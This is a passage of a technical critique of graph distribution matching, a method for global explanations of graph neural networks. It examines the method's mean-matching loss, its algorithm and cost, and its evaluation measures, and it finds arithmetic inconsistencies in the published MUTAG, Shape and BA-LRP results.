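$\mathcal{G}_c$ is the set of training graphs in class *c*, $S_c$ is the set of interpretive graphs for that class, and $\bar{f}_t$ is the feature extractor's average embedding of a set of graphs at training step *t*. The loss is the squared distance between the average embeddings of $\mathcal{G}_c$ and $S_c$. If the training graphs' embeddings average (3, 1) and the interpretive graphs' embeddings average (2, 1.5), the loss is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

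This loss does not reward a high class score, because the label only determines which training graphs enter the average. Minimizing it therefore does not push GDM toward the molecule with ten nitro groups that a search for the highest score would find. In the toy model whose embedding counts nitro groups and carbon atoms, the class average was (2, 10) and that molecule was at (10, 10), so its loss is 64. GNNInterpreter's cosine term had the same value for the average and for a molecule with ten nitro groups and fifty carbons, but GDM's loss for that molecule is 1,664.

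Why should graphs with the same average embedding train a similar model? Zhao and Bilen give a partial answer by looking at the gradients. For a graph with embedding *h*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the classifier's weights for class *j* is

$$(p_j - y_j)\,h$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class *j*, and $y_j$ is 1 if *j* is the true class and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at the start of training the model gives every graph about the same probabilities. The factor in brackets is then the same for every graph in a class, and the average gradient is that factor times the average embedding. Real and interpretive graphs with equal averages therefore change the classifier in the same way.

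Later in training, the gradient gives more weight to graphs that the model predicts poorly, while GDM still weights all graphs equally. The argument also directly covers only the classifier's weights, not the feature extractor, which Nian and colleagues themselves say contains most of what the model learns.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Nian and colleagues describe their loss as an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as

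$$\text{MMD}(F, p, q) = \sup_{f \in F}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[f(y)]\right)$$

Each function *f* in the set *F* assigns a number to every item, and the average of these numbers may differ between distributions *p* and *q*. The MMD is the largest such difference over all functions in *F*.

The result depends on how rich the set of functions is. Gretton and colleagues prove that for some rich sets, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. They illustrate this with a normal distribution and a more sharply peaked one that have the same mean and variance, which a poorer set would fail to separate. A function from a rich set can separate them because it can be high where one distribution is denser and low where the other is.

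GDM's loss corresponds to a very limited set of functions, those that compute a weighted sum of the coordinates of the embeddings at step *t*, with a weight vector *u* of length at most 1. For each function, the gap between the averages is the dot product of *u* and the difference between the two mean embeddings. This gap is largest when *u* points in the direction of that difference, where it equals the difference's length. Squaring this length gives $L_{DM}$.

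*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of the mathematics, confirms that with such linear functions the comparison retains only the mean of each distribution. Despite the method's name, a GDM loss of zero therefore shows only that the means match, and the distributions may still differ.

### One graph for two halves of a class

Suppose half the molecules in a class have a nitro group at each end of a long carbon chain and embed at (2, 0). The other half have an amine group at each end and embed at (0, 2). The class average is (1, 1). A single interpretive graph that embeds at (1, 1) has zero loss, while a real molecule from either half has a loss of 1² + 1² = 2. Under GDM, a graph that resembles neither half therefore has a lower loss than every real molecule in the class.

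One such graph is a chain with a nitro group at one end and an amine group at the other. A reader might conclude that the model requires both groups, when either is enough.

Matching at many training steps doesn't necessarily solve this. Nian and colleagues' GCN has three layers and averages its node vectors, so each atom's vector depends only on atoms within about three bonds. If the chain is long enough, no atom's vector depends on both ends. The atoms near the nitro group then have the same vectors as in the nitro molecules, and those near the amine group have the same vectors as in the amine molecules. Both groups have three atoms, counting hydrogen, so all the molecules are the same size. The mixed molecule's embedding is therefore exactly halfway between those of the nitro and amine molecules, whatever the parameters are. If training moves those two embeddings to (3, 0) and (0, 1),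 the mixed molecule's embedding moves to (1.5, 0.5), and the loss is still zero.

It would not train the classifier in the same way, though. Suppose the model now gives the true class a probability of 0.9 for the nitro molecules but only 0.5 for the amine molecules, which are back at (2, 0) and (0, 2). By the formula above, the average gradient for the true class is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-0.1\,(2, 0) - 0.5\,(0, 2)\right] = (-0.1,\, -0.5)$$

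The real data's gradient is five times as large for the second weight, where the model still has more to learn. With a linear classifier and two classes, the mixed molecule has a probability of 0.75 and a gradient of −0.25 × (1, 1), which is the same for both weights.

A richer set of functions would detect the mismatch. Such sets usually come from a kernel, a formula *k* for the similarity of two points, and the squared MMD is

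$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of real points, pairs of interpretive points, and mixed pairs. With the kernel $(x \cdot y + 1)^2$, the squared MMD also depends on the spread of the points. For the two halves and the single graph at (1, 1), the three averages are 13, 9 and 9, so the squared MMD is 13 + 9 − 18 = 4. With one interpretive graph in each half, it is 13 + 13 − 26 = 0.

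In *M3D*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Networks trained on ten synthetic images per class were 48.9% accurate when the method matched only the means. Also matching the variance raised accuracy to 52.1%, and adding the skewness, a measure of asymmetry, raised it to 53.9%. A kernel version that matches every such property at once reached 63.5%, but it also included other improvements, such as extracting several small images from each synthetic one, so the kernel may not account for the whole gain.

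A single interpretive graph is one point, so it cannot reproduce two clusters, whatever the kernel. *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2023) calls matching a distribution with so few samples "inherently intractable". GDM can produce any number of graphs per class, but its loss doesn't require them to spread out. The loss is zero for two graphs at (2, 0) and (0, 2), for two at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and for two copies of the mixed molecule.

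### The algorithm

GDM alternates between updating the interpretive graphs and updating the GNN:

1. Start each interpretive graph as a random subgraph of a training graph. In the first version, it has as many nodes as the average graph in its class.
2. Give the GNN random parameters.
3. Draw a batch of interpretive graphs and a batch of real graphs for each class. Compute the loss with the current feature extractor.
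4. Change the interpretive graphs by one gradient step to reduce the loss, leaving the GNN as it is.
5. Train the GNN for one ordinary step on the real graphs. It never trains on the interpretive ones.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the GNN has finished training.
7. Return to step 2 with new random parameters but keep the interpretive graphs. The first version does this a set number of times, *K*.

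To get a gradient for the edges in step 4, GDM uses soft edges, as GNNInterpreter does.

The starting point can affect an interpretive graph as much as the search does. BA-Motif graphs have 25 nodes on average, so an interpretive graph of average size can start out as nearly a whole real graph, including its house or five-node cycle. A house in the finished interpretive graph may therefore come from the starting graph rather than from GDM's search.

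The algorithm also doesn't give every training step equal influence, although the formal problem does. Suppose an interpretive graph is a single number, and each gradient step moves it a tenth of the way towards the value that best matches the model at that moment. After 50 more steps, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of any earlier influence remains, so the final number depends almost entirely on those 50 steps. Smaller gradient steps would average over a longer period. The step size therefore affects how much the interpretive graphs reflect early training, even though it doesn't appear in the formal problem.

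GDM differs from Zhao and Bilen's method mainly in following a GNN through training. They compute embeddings with many randomly initialised networks that they never train, and they report that this works at least as well as using trained networks. *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* disagrees, arguing that random networks cover only a small part of the possible models and that the link between embeddings and gradients requires matching throughout training. This matters for explanation because if untrained GNNs produce equally useful graphs, as Nian, Jin and Lin found in a side experiment, the usefulness of the graphs can't be evidence that they record what happened during training.

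### Keeping the graphs close to the data

GDM adds two terms to the loss, with weights α and β:

$$L_c = L_{DM} + \alpha L_{\text{feat}} + \beta L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The sparsity term discourages graphs with too many edges. For each interpretive graph, it is

$$\max(\bar{\Omega} - \epsilon,\, 0)$$

where $\bar{\Omega}$ is the average edge probability over all pairs of nodes, and ε is the average for the graphs at the start. A molecule with 15 atoms and 16 bonds has 32 ones among the 225 entries of its adjacency matrix, an average of 0.142. If ε has this value, a graph whose average rises to 0.20 gets a penalty of 0.058. A graph whose average falls to 0.05 gets none. Nian and colleagues say the term prevents graphs from becoming too sparse or too dense, but their formula penalises only the dense ones.

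The feature term helps preserve rare kinds of nodes. Most atoms in MUTAG are carbon, and without a constraint the search might replace all the others with carbon. The term averages the node features within each graph, then over the class, and takes the squared distance between the averages for the real and interpretive graphs. If a class is 70% carbon, 10% nitrogen and 20% oxygen, interpretive graphs made only of carbon have a penalty of 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14.

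Nian and colleagues use this term only for MUTAG, which they call the only dataset with node features, but they also say that nodes in the sentiment graphs have word embeddings as features. For the sentiment graphs, the objective doesn't require an interpretive node's features to correspond to an actual word, so the node may be hard to read.

Both terms compare the interpretive graphs with the data without using the model. They make the graphs more realistic, but any resemblance they produce is not evidence about what the GNN learned.

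### What it costs

Suppose each batch has $B_1$ interpretive graphs and $B_2$ real ones, with *m* edges per graph. Updating the interpretive graphs takes on the order of $m(B_1 + B_2)$ operations per step, and training the GNN takes another $mB_2$. Over *T* steps, the total is

$$O\left(mT(B_1 + 2B_2)\right)$$

With 20 interpretive graphs and 100 real ones, a single run of GDM takes 2.2 times as much computation as ordinary training. Nian and colleagues conclude that GDM takes about as much computation as training the GNN, which is true of a single run. The formula in the first version of the paper also includes a factor *K* for the number of runs, which the published version omits. Ten runs would take 22 times as much computation as training the GNN once.

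This can still be faster than the alternatives. Nian and colleagues report that GDM took 218 seconds to generate ten graphs per class for MUTAG, compared with 838 seconds for XGNN, which has to choose every edge of every graph separately.

### Many runs in one set of graphs

The published formula follows a single training run, but the experiments did not. In describing their setup, Nian and colleagues mention "regular model restarts", which sample several training trajectories so that the graphs suit many initialisations. Nian, Jin and Lin had put this into the formula itself, with an outer average over the random starting parameters $\theta_0$:

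$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim P}\left[\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\sum_{c} L_{DM}\left(f_{\theta_t}(S_c)\right)\right]\right]$$

Restarts are useful because a surrogate begins from its own random parameters, and graphs fitted to one run might train a GNN well only from that run's starting point. Restarts also address Nian, Jin and Lin's criticism that a post-hoc explanation fitted to one finished model can change with the initialisation.

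But restarts also change what the graphs describe, because every run shapes them. If GDM uses ten runs, at most one produced the model that the developer will release. Suppose the GNN learned to rely on nitro groups in nine runs and on chlorine in the run that the developer kept. Graphs that suit all ten runs would mostly reflect the reliance on nitro groups.

The interpretive graphs are therefore better understood as a summary of what this kind of GNN tends to learn from this dataset. That can help a developer decide whether the data are suitable, but it is much less useful to an auditor who needs to know why a particular model behaves as it does.

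With a single run, GDM's graphs would stay linked to one model, but the final set, like the final patterns of a self-explaining GNN, still wouldn't show the order in which the model learned. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the graphs therefore can't help a developer detect abnormal behaviour during training.

### Three measures

Nian and colleagues evaluate interpretive graphs in three ways. Φ is the target model, $\Phi^s$ is the surrogate, and the test set contains *N* real graphs $G_i$ with true labels $y_i$.

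*Predictive accuracy* is the share of interpretive graphs that the target model assigns to the intended class. Measuring it requires no retraining. XGNN and GNNInterpreter directly optimise something close to it, whereas GDM doesn't optimise it, so a high value is more informative about GDM than about them. However, predictive accuracy would not reveal the mixed molecule. A linear classifier gives a graph halfway between two groups the average of their scores, so if the model assigns both groups to the class, it assigns the mixture there too.

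*Model fidelity* is the share of test graphs on which the surrogate and the target model give the same label:

$$\text{Model fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\Phi^s(G_i) = \Phi(G_i)\right]$$

*Model utility* is the share of test graphs that the surrogate labels correctly:

$$\text{Model utility} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\Phi^s(G_i) = y_i\right]$$

Suppose there are two classes and ten test molecules, and the target model and the surrogate each label eight correctly. Model utility is then 80%. If both get the same two molecules wrong, they agree on everything and model fidelity is 100%. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on four molecules and model fidelity is 60%. Only fidelity shows whether the surrogate has copied the target model's mistakes. When the target model makes no mistakes on the test set, its labels are the true labels, so the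 two measures are equal.

In the earlier version, Nian, Jin and Lin use "fidelity" for what the published paper calls predictive accuracy, and they do not measure agreement between the surrogate and the target model. The published paper added that measure, and its claim that earlier methods fail to recover the training procedure depends on it.

### Two definitions of model fidelity

The published paper also defines model fidelity in a second way, as the cosine similarity between the class probabilities that the two models give the same graphs. The two definitions can rank the same surrogates in opposite orders:

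| Target model | Surrogate | Cosine similarity | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.92 | no |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.73 | yes |

Each definition has a weakness. Label agreement ignores confidence, so it treats a near tie and a near certainty as the same prediction. Cosine similarity can be high for models with little in common. For example, a surrogate that has learned nothing and always outputs (0.5, 0.5) has a similarity of 0.78 with a target model that outputs (0.9, 0.1).

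The caption of the paper's first figure describes another variant, which compares the models' scores before softmax. These scores can be negative, so the result can be very different from comparing probabilities. If the scores behind the first row of the table were (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2), their cosine similarity would be −1 instead of 0.92.

That figure tracks model fidelity on MUTAG during training, with the surrogate and the target model starting from the same parameters. Nian and colleagues use it to introduce their claim that graphs from XGNN and GNNInterpreter do not recover the training procedure. For their main results, they use label agreement between finished models, which doesn't test whether the two models learned in the same order.

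## What the graph distribution matching experiments found

On MUTAG, the surrogate model trained on GDM's graphs gave the same label as the target model for 94.73% of the test molecules, compared with 89.47% for the surrogate trained on XGNN's graphs. Nian and colleagues argue that earlier global methods fail to recover the training procedure. A lead of about five percentage points is small for such a strong claim, so much depends on their other experiments and on how reliable the figures are.

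### How the experiments worked

The target model is always the GCN described in the first section. In the 2023 version of the paper, Nian, Jin and Lin say they used 85% of each dataset for training and 15% for testing, made the interpretive graphs from the training data alone, and ran each evaluation five times. They produced 1, 5 or 10 graphs per class for MUTAG and the three synthetic datasets, and 10, 50 or 100 for the two sentiment datasets.

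A surrogate's score means little unless one knows how well other graphs would have done. The two versions of the paper compare GDM with several alternatives:

- XGNN, on MUTAG only, because it relies on chemical rules.
- GNNInterpreter, which the published version added.
- Ordinary graphs drawn at random from the training set, with no explanation method involved.
- A "last-snapshot" version of GDM, which matches average embeddings in the finished model only.

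The published paper also tests GLGExplainer after converting its output to graphs.

### Ten graphs per class on MUTAG

The main comparison with XGNN used ten graphs per class:

| Source of the surrogate's training graphs | Model fidelity | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| GDM | 94.73% | 82.45% |
| XGNN | 89.47% | 68.40% |

Nian and colleagues report fidelity only as percentages, but GDM's equals 18/19 and XGNN's equals 17/19, so the test set apparently had 19 molecules and GDM led by one. A 95% confidence interval around 17/19 runs from about 67% to 99%, which easily includes GDM's result.

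The difference in utility is larger. XGNN's surrogate labelled 13 of the 19 molecules correctly, while GDM's surrogates averaged between 15 and 16. Calling every molecule mutagenic would get about 13 right, since 125 of the 188 molecules in MUTAG are mutagenic.

The 2023 version judged XGNN by utility but left it out of the table of utility results, explaining that XGNN's utility was similar to that of random training molecules. Elsewhere, it described the result as close to random guessing. These baselines differ, because surrogates trained on random molecules were right 75% of the time. Only the published paper measures model fidelity, and on that measure XGNN did nearly as well as GDM.

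### The fidelity curve during training

An experiment that compares the two models' outputs throughout training, also on MUTAG, gives better evidence for the claim. The models start from the same parameters, so their outputs match perfectly at first. The similarity stays close to 1 with GDM's graphs but falls with graphs from XGNN or GNNInterpreter.

This is the only experiment that compares the models during training, so it tests whether the training procedure was recovered more directly than comparing finished models would. But it covers one small dataset, and its similarity measure, the cosine between scores before softmax, is hard to interpret. Softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores (2, 1) and (−1, −2) both give the first class a probability of 73%, even though their cosine is −0.8. A falling curve can therefore mean that the models disagree about molecules,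 or only that their scores have shifted in a way that doesn't affect any prediction.

The limitation that Nian and colleagues acknowledge would remain even if the curve were flat, because one fixed set of graphs can't show the order in which the model learned.

### Utility on all six datasets

Nian, Jin and Lin give utility for every dataset. The table shows the results with the largest number of graphs per class, in percent.

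| Dataset | Graphs per class | GDM | Last snapshot only | Random training graphs | GCN trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 10 | 82.5 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 88.6 |
| BA-Motif | 10 | 98.0 | 89.3 | 84.3 | 100 |
| BA-LRP | 10 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 98.0 |
| Shape | 10 | 100 | 70.0 | 87.4 | 100 |
| Graph-Twitter | 100 | 59.5 | 57.4 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Graph-SST5 | 100 | 44.4 | 42.3 | 25.3 | 44.4 |

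GDM ranks first on every dataset. Its most impressive result is on Graph-SST5, where its surrogate is as accurate as a GCN trained on thousands of sentences. A surrogate trained on random sentences does little better than guessing among the five classes.

However, 100 graphs per class means 500 graphs for Graph-SST5, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation. With ten graphs per class, GDM's utility on that dataset is 35.7%. On Shape, ten graphs per class is 40 graphs, almost half of the training set.

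Random graphs sometimes score higher than GDM when fewer graphs are used. With one graph per class on BA-LRP, random graphs reached 77.5% and GDM 71.6%. With five per class on MUTAG, random molecules reached 80.7% and GDM 77.2%. On Shape, though, GDM reached 93.3% with one graph per class, compared with 33.2% for random graphs.

### Does following the training trajectory help?

The last-snapshot version is meant to show how much GDM gains from following the training trajectory. Its utility is lower than GDM's on every dataset in the table, and on Shape it is well below that of random graphs. The published paper also reports this version's model fidelity, which is 56.84% on MUTAG and 46.40% on BA-Motif. BA-Motif has two equally common classes, so a surrogate that always gave the same label would have scored higher.

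Nian, Jin and Lin conclude that the trajectory contains information the finished model lacks, but another of their experiments makes this doubtful. They ran GDM with untrained networks, drawing new random parameters each time, and then trained surrogates on the resulting graphs as usual. The figures are utility in percent, with the same number of graphs per class as before.

| Dataset | GDM with training | GDM with untrained networks |
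|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| BA-Motif | 98.0 | 100 |
| BA-LRP | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| Shape | 100 | 100 |
| Graph-Twitter | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Graph-SST5 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

Graphs made with untrained networks are about as useful, even though those networks have no trajectory. The last-snapshot version may do worse because it matches embeddings in too few networks. Graphs can match one network's average embedding in ways that don't carry over to others, whereas both methods in this table use many different parameter settings. Matching embeddings in many finished networks would help separate the two explanations.

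In another table, Nian, Jin and Lin list the Graph-SST5 scores from the untrained networks as the results of ordinary GDM, so they may have mixed up the two sets of results.

### Embeddings, class probabilities and penalties

Nian, Jin and Lin also tried matching the model's class probabilities instead of its embeddings, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Utility fell to 59.7% on MUTAG, 66.4% on BA-LRP and 32.0% on Graph-SST5, with smaller drops on the other datasets, which supports the decision to match embeddings. This makes sense because the GCN's embedding has 256 numbers, while the probabilities for two classes contain only one independent number. Many graphs that would affect a new model's training quite differently can therefore share the same class probability.

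The two penalties seem to matter less. On MUTAG, utility was 82.45% for every weight on the feature term from 0.005 to 0.5, and 80.70% at a weight of 1. Nian, Jin and Lin write that a stricter constraint slightly increases utility, but their results show no change followed by a slight decrease. When the weight on the sparsity term exceeded 0.5, utility began to fall on most datasets, but not on Shape.

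### Local explainers and logistic regression

Nian, Jin and Lin also trained surrogates on subgraphs produced by local explainers, with as many subgraphs per class as GDM had graphs. They used GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Captum, a software library of methods that score how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction.

The next experiment used logistic regression, which needs no separate explainer. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights can serve as a global explanation. The inputs were the entries of each graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every edge, with the nodes sorted by number of neighbours. The most heavily weighted entries formed the explanation.

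| Dataset | GDM | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Captum | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 82.5 | 73.7 | 75.6 | 89.2 | 93.3 |
| BA-Motif | 98.0 | 93.2 | 62.6 | 52.0 | 100 |
| BA-LRP | 94.9 | 58.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 100 |
| Shape | 100 | 89.0 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 100 |
| Graph-Twitter | 59.5 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 42.1 |
| Graph-SST5 | 44.4 | 43.0 | 28.4 | 28.8 | 22.7 |

GDM scores higher than the local explainers in every case except one. The exception is Captum, whose subgraphs gave a utility of 89.2% on MUTAG. Nian, Jin and Lin overlook this result when they say GDM scores higher than the other explanation methods. GNNExplainer comes within two points of GDM on both sentiment datasets.

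The scores on BA-LRP are low because its classes differ in how edges are spread over the whole graph, and cutting out a subgraph destroys that information. By contrast, whole graphs picked at random reached 88.4%.

Logistic regression did at least as well as GDM on the four datasets where structure alone predicts the labels well. With all its inputs, it was 96.7% accurate on MUTAG, better than the GCN that GDM was explaining. It did poorly on the sentiment datasets, presumably because the Laplacian contains no words. The comparison with GDM is rough because Nian, Jin and Lin do not describe how they trained a model on the selected entries. Still, a developer whose data resemble MUTAG might be better off replacing the GCN with logistic regression than explaining it.

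Another experiment tested PGExplainer on data that differed from the GCN's training data. Its utility on BA-Motif was 80.1% when the GCN had also trained on BA-Motif, and 75.3% when the GCN had trained on BA-LRP. Nian, Jin and Lin present this drop as a reason to prefer explanations made during training, which don't depend on what data a user supplies later. But they did not run GDM in this experiment, and the drop is smaller than the gap between their own two figures for PGExplainer on BA-Motif, 80.1% here and 62.6% in the table above, for what appears to be the same setup.

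### What the interpretive graphs look like

In the 2023 version, the target model assigned at least 90% of GDM's graphs to the intended class on every dataset. On MUTAG, GDM's predictive accuracy was 96.7% and XGNN's was 100%. But XGNN's utility was much lower, so graphs that the target model classifies confidently aren't necessarily good training data. The last-snapshot variant had a predictive accuracy of only 66.6% on MUTAG and 68.3% on BA-Motif, though it scored slightly higher than GDM on BA-LRP.

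GDM's graphs mostly show the expected patterns. Those for BA-Motif contain houses for one class and five-node cycles for the other, and those for BA-LRP look like trees for one class and contain rings for the other. Nian, Jin and Lin limited the molecules to 15 atoms to keep them readable. One graph for the mutagenic class has two nitro groups, another has a nitro group and a carbon ring, and a third has several carbon rings. The graphs for the non-mutagenic class have fewer nitro groups and more chlorine, bromine and fluorine.

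The carbon rings show a weakness of matching averages. Rings are common in both classes of MUTAG, but GDM's loss compares the interpretive graphs only with real graphs of the same class, so it reproduces whatever is typical of that class, even if the other class has it too. A reader who sees several rings in an interpretive graph might conclude that the model associates rings with mutagenicity. To find what differs between the classes, the reader has to compare the graphs for both.

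On the Shape dataset, the interpretive graphs for wheels and stars look much alike. Nian, Jin and Lin suggest that this is why the target model sometimes confuses them, but their table shows no such confusion, since it gives a predictive accuracy of 100% for Shape.

Comparing each finished graph with the piece of a training graph it started from would show how much GDM changed it. The comparison would also be a first test of the claim that publishing the graphs leaks no training data.

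### Checking the figures against each other

Simple arithmetic on the published tables reveals several contradictions that Nian and colleagues do not discuss. The calculations below are derived from their figures.

The test set sizes don't match the description. A 15% share of MUTAG would be 28 molecules, but the results fit 19, which is 10%. Logistic regression's scores of 93.33% and 96.66% instead fit 28 and 29 correct answers out of 30, so it probably had a different test set.

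The number of runs is also doubtful. GDM's utility on MUTAG is 82.45% with a standard deviation of 2.48. Three runs with 16, 16 and 15 correct answers out of 19 produce these values, apart from rounding, but no five runs on 19 molecules can average 82.45%. For random molecules, the reported 75.43% and 6.56 fit runs with 16, 14 and 13 correct answers. The best run with random molecules therefore equalled GDM's best, and GDM's total lead over three runs was four correct answers.

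The most serious problem is that some of the fidelity and utility figures cannot describe the same models. Let *a* be the target model's accuracy, *u* the surrogate's accuracy (its utility), and *f* the fidelity. On any graph that both models label correctly, they agree, and this happens on at least a share *a* + *u* − 1 of the graphs. If their accuracies differ, they must disagree on at least the share of graphs that makes up the difference. Hence

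$$a + u - 1 \;\leq\; f \;\leq\; 1 - |a - u|$$

For a target model that is always right, both limits equal *u*. The table applies the formula to four published results, in percent.

| Result | Target accuracy | Utility | Possible fidelity | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GDM, 10 per class | 88.63 | 82.45 | 71.1 to 93.8 | 94.73 |
| MUTAG, XGNN, 10 per class | 88.63 | 68.40 | 57.0 to 79.8 | 89.47 |
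| Shape, GDM, 1 per class | 100 | 93.33 | 93.3 | 32.00 |
| BA-LRP, random, 10 per class | 97.95 | 88.38 | 86.3 to 90.4 | 52.38 |

All four reported fidelities fall outside the possible range. GDM's fidelity on MUTAG is outside it by less than a percentage point, which could be a side effect of the small test set. XGNN's is too high by about two molecules. Its surrogate got 13 of the 19 molecules right and disagreed with the target model on two, so the target model can have got at most 15 right, or 79%, but its reported accuracy is almost 89%.

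The two measures most likely come from different experiments. The utility figures for GDM and random graphs in this table match those in the 2023 version to two decimal places. Shape's utility figures are possible with three runs on ten test graphs, but a fidelity of 32.00% is not, because it would require 9.6 agreements out of 30. With five runs, it would be 16 agreements out of 50. Nian and colleagues may have kept their old utility results and measured fidelity later with newly trained models or a different data split.

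Each column could then be correct by itself, but the Shape result would still be troubling. If the new target model was also perfect, the new surrogates labelled only 32% of the test graphs correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, and the 93% from 2023 did not replicate. If the new target model was much worse than the old one, the paper's stated accuracy doesn't apply to the model whose fidelity it reports.

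GDM's fidelity also differs between tables. On Shape, it is 84.00% in one table and 64.00% in the ablation, a gap of two test graphs out of ten. On MUTAG, the highest fidelity in another table is 78.95%, or 15 of 19 molecules, which is lower than XGNN's 17. These differences are larger than GDM's lead over XGNN. The paper also doesn't report how often two GCNs agree when both train on the full data from different random starts, so it is unclear what fidelity to expect from a perfect explanation.

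### How far the claim holds on each dataset

On MUTAG, XGNN's surrogate agreed with the target model on all but two molecules, if the fidelity figure is right, so it is too strong to say that XGNN fails to recover the target. XGNN's utility was clearly lower than GDM's, and its similarity to the target fell during training. These results suggest that GDM's graphs are better training data, but the test set is too small to show by how much.

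BA-Motif gives firmer support to GDM itself. GDM's surrogate was 98% accurate on about 100 test graphs, and since the target model made no mistakes, the surrogate must have agreed with it 98% of the time. The disadvantage of explaining only the finished model is harder to estimate. The last-snapshot version had a utility of 89.3% in 2023 and a fidelity of 46.40% in the published paper, though the two should be equal when the target model is perfect. GDM's lead is about nine points by the first figure and more than fifty by the second.

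The fidelity figures for Shape and BA-LRP contradict the other results too badly to support a ranking of methods. Judged by utility alone, GDM seems to beat random graphs on both datasets with at least five graphs per class, but that comparison doesn't include any earlier global method.

On Graph-SST5, GDM's 19-point lead over random sentences is too large to be an accident of the test set, which had at least 850 sentences. This is good evidence that GDM can compress a dataset, but much weaker evidence that it reproduces a particular model, because the target model mislabels more than half of the sentences. Two models that are each right 44% of the time could agree on every sentence or on none. On Graph-Twitter, GDM leads random tweets by only four points, and two models that are each right about 60% of the time could still disagree on most of the tweets. The comparisons on both sentiment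 datasets left out XGNN, so GNNInterpreter's results are the only evidence there about earlier methods that search for high-scoring graphs.

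## Whether retraining on explanations tests the model or the data

A surrogate can agree with the target model without learning anything from it. If two GNNs each classify 90% of molecules correctly in a two-class task, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82%, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. In practice the agreement is usually higher, because some molecules are hard for any GNN. High model fidelity may therefore mean only that both models learned the same task.

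Retraining on GDM's explanations may test the data rather than the model because GDM relies on the true labels. These labels determine which training graphs enter each class average, and the surrogate trains on interpretive graphs with the same class labels. GDM never uses the target model's predictions as labels, so the target's mistakes can affect the surrogate only through the embeddings.

On Graph-SST5, with 100 graphs per class, surrogates trained on GDM's graphs were 19 points more accurate than those trained on random sentences. Yet Nian and colleagues report almost the same model fidelity, between 41% and 42%, for GDM, GNNInterpreter and random sentences. The two measures may come from different runs. If they are comparable, GDM's graphs taught surrogates the task far better than random sentences did, but did not help them match the target's behaviour any more closely.

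### Retraining on explanations and on what they leave out

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a test of explanations in 2018, for image classifiers. The benchmark GNNX-Bench applies the idea to local explanations of GNNs. Kosan and colleagues trained one new GNN, $\Phi_S$, on the explanation subgraphs alone, and another, $\Phi_R$, on what remained of each graph after they removed its explanation. Both learned from the same labels as the original GNN, Φ. The scores are ratios of test accuracy:

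$$\text{Reproducibility}^+ = \frac{\text{ACC}(\Phi_S)}{\text{ACC}(\Phi)}, \qquad \text{Reproducibility}^- = \frac{\text{ACC}(\Phi_R)}{\text{ACC}(\Phi)}$$

If the original GNN is 87% accurate and the GNN trained on explanations is 78% accurate, Reproducibility⁺ is 0.90. Kosan and colleagues say this score shows whether retraining recovers the original predictions, but it compares only accuracies. Two GNNs with the same accuracy get a score of 1 even if they make different mistakes, so the score measures something closer to model utility than to model fidelity.

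The benchmark covers seven explainers (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, TAGExplainer, GEM, CF² and RCExplainer) and six datasets (Mutagenicity, MUTAG, AIDS, NCI1, IMDB and a set of proteins). Reproducibility⁺ mostly rose as explanations got larger, but it seldom reached 1. Reproducibility⁻ stayed close to 1 even after the removal of the highest-ranked edges. Kosan and colleagues give these results as curves for six of the explainers and print numbers only for SubgraphX, on five datasets:

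| Dataset | Explanation alone, 1 edge | Explanation alone, 10 edges | Remainder, 1 edge removed | Remainder, 10 edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| MUTAG | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| IMDB | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AIDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NCI1 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

SubgraphX's explanations mostly restored the full accuracy, contrary to the general finding, but Kosan and colleagues call these results unreliable. SubgraphX took 26.5 hours to explain 435 molecules, so they ran it only on test graphs, which left few graphs for retraining.

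The MUTAG scores are especially weak evidence. Reproducibility⁺ is 1.08 with four edges, 0.11 with five and 1.08 with seven. The original GCN is 92.5% accurate, so 1.08 means perfect accuracy. Every MUTAG score and its standard deviation are consistent with ten runs in which the new GNN got either all the test molecules right or all of them wrong each time. That would happen if the test set contained a single molecule, or two of the same class. The test set would have about two molecules if it were a tenth of a tenth of MUTAG, since a tenth of MUTAG is 19 molecules.

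### Why the remainder is often enough

The data contain more than one pattern that predicts the label, which explains the curves for the other explainers. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset has both a nitro group and a certain side chain, and the harmless molecules have neither. The target relies on the nitro group alone, and an explainer correctly marks it. A new GNN trained on what is left of the molecules can learn the side chain instead, so Reproducibility⁻ is 1 even though the explanation was right.

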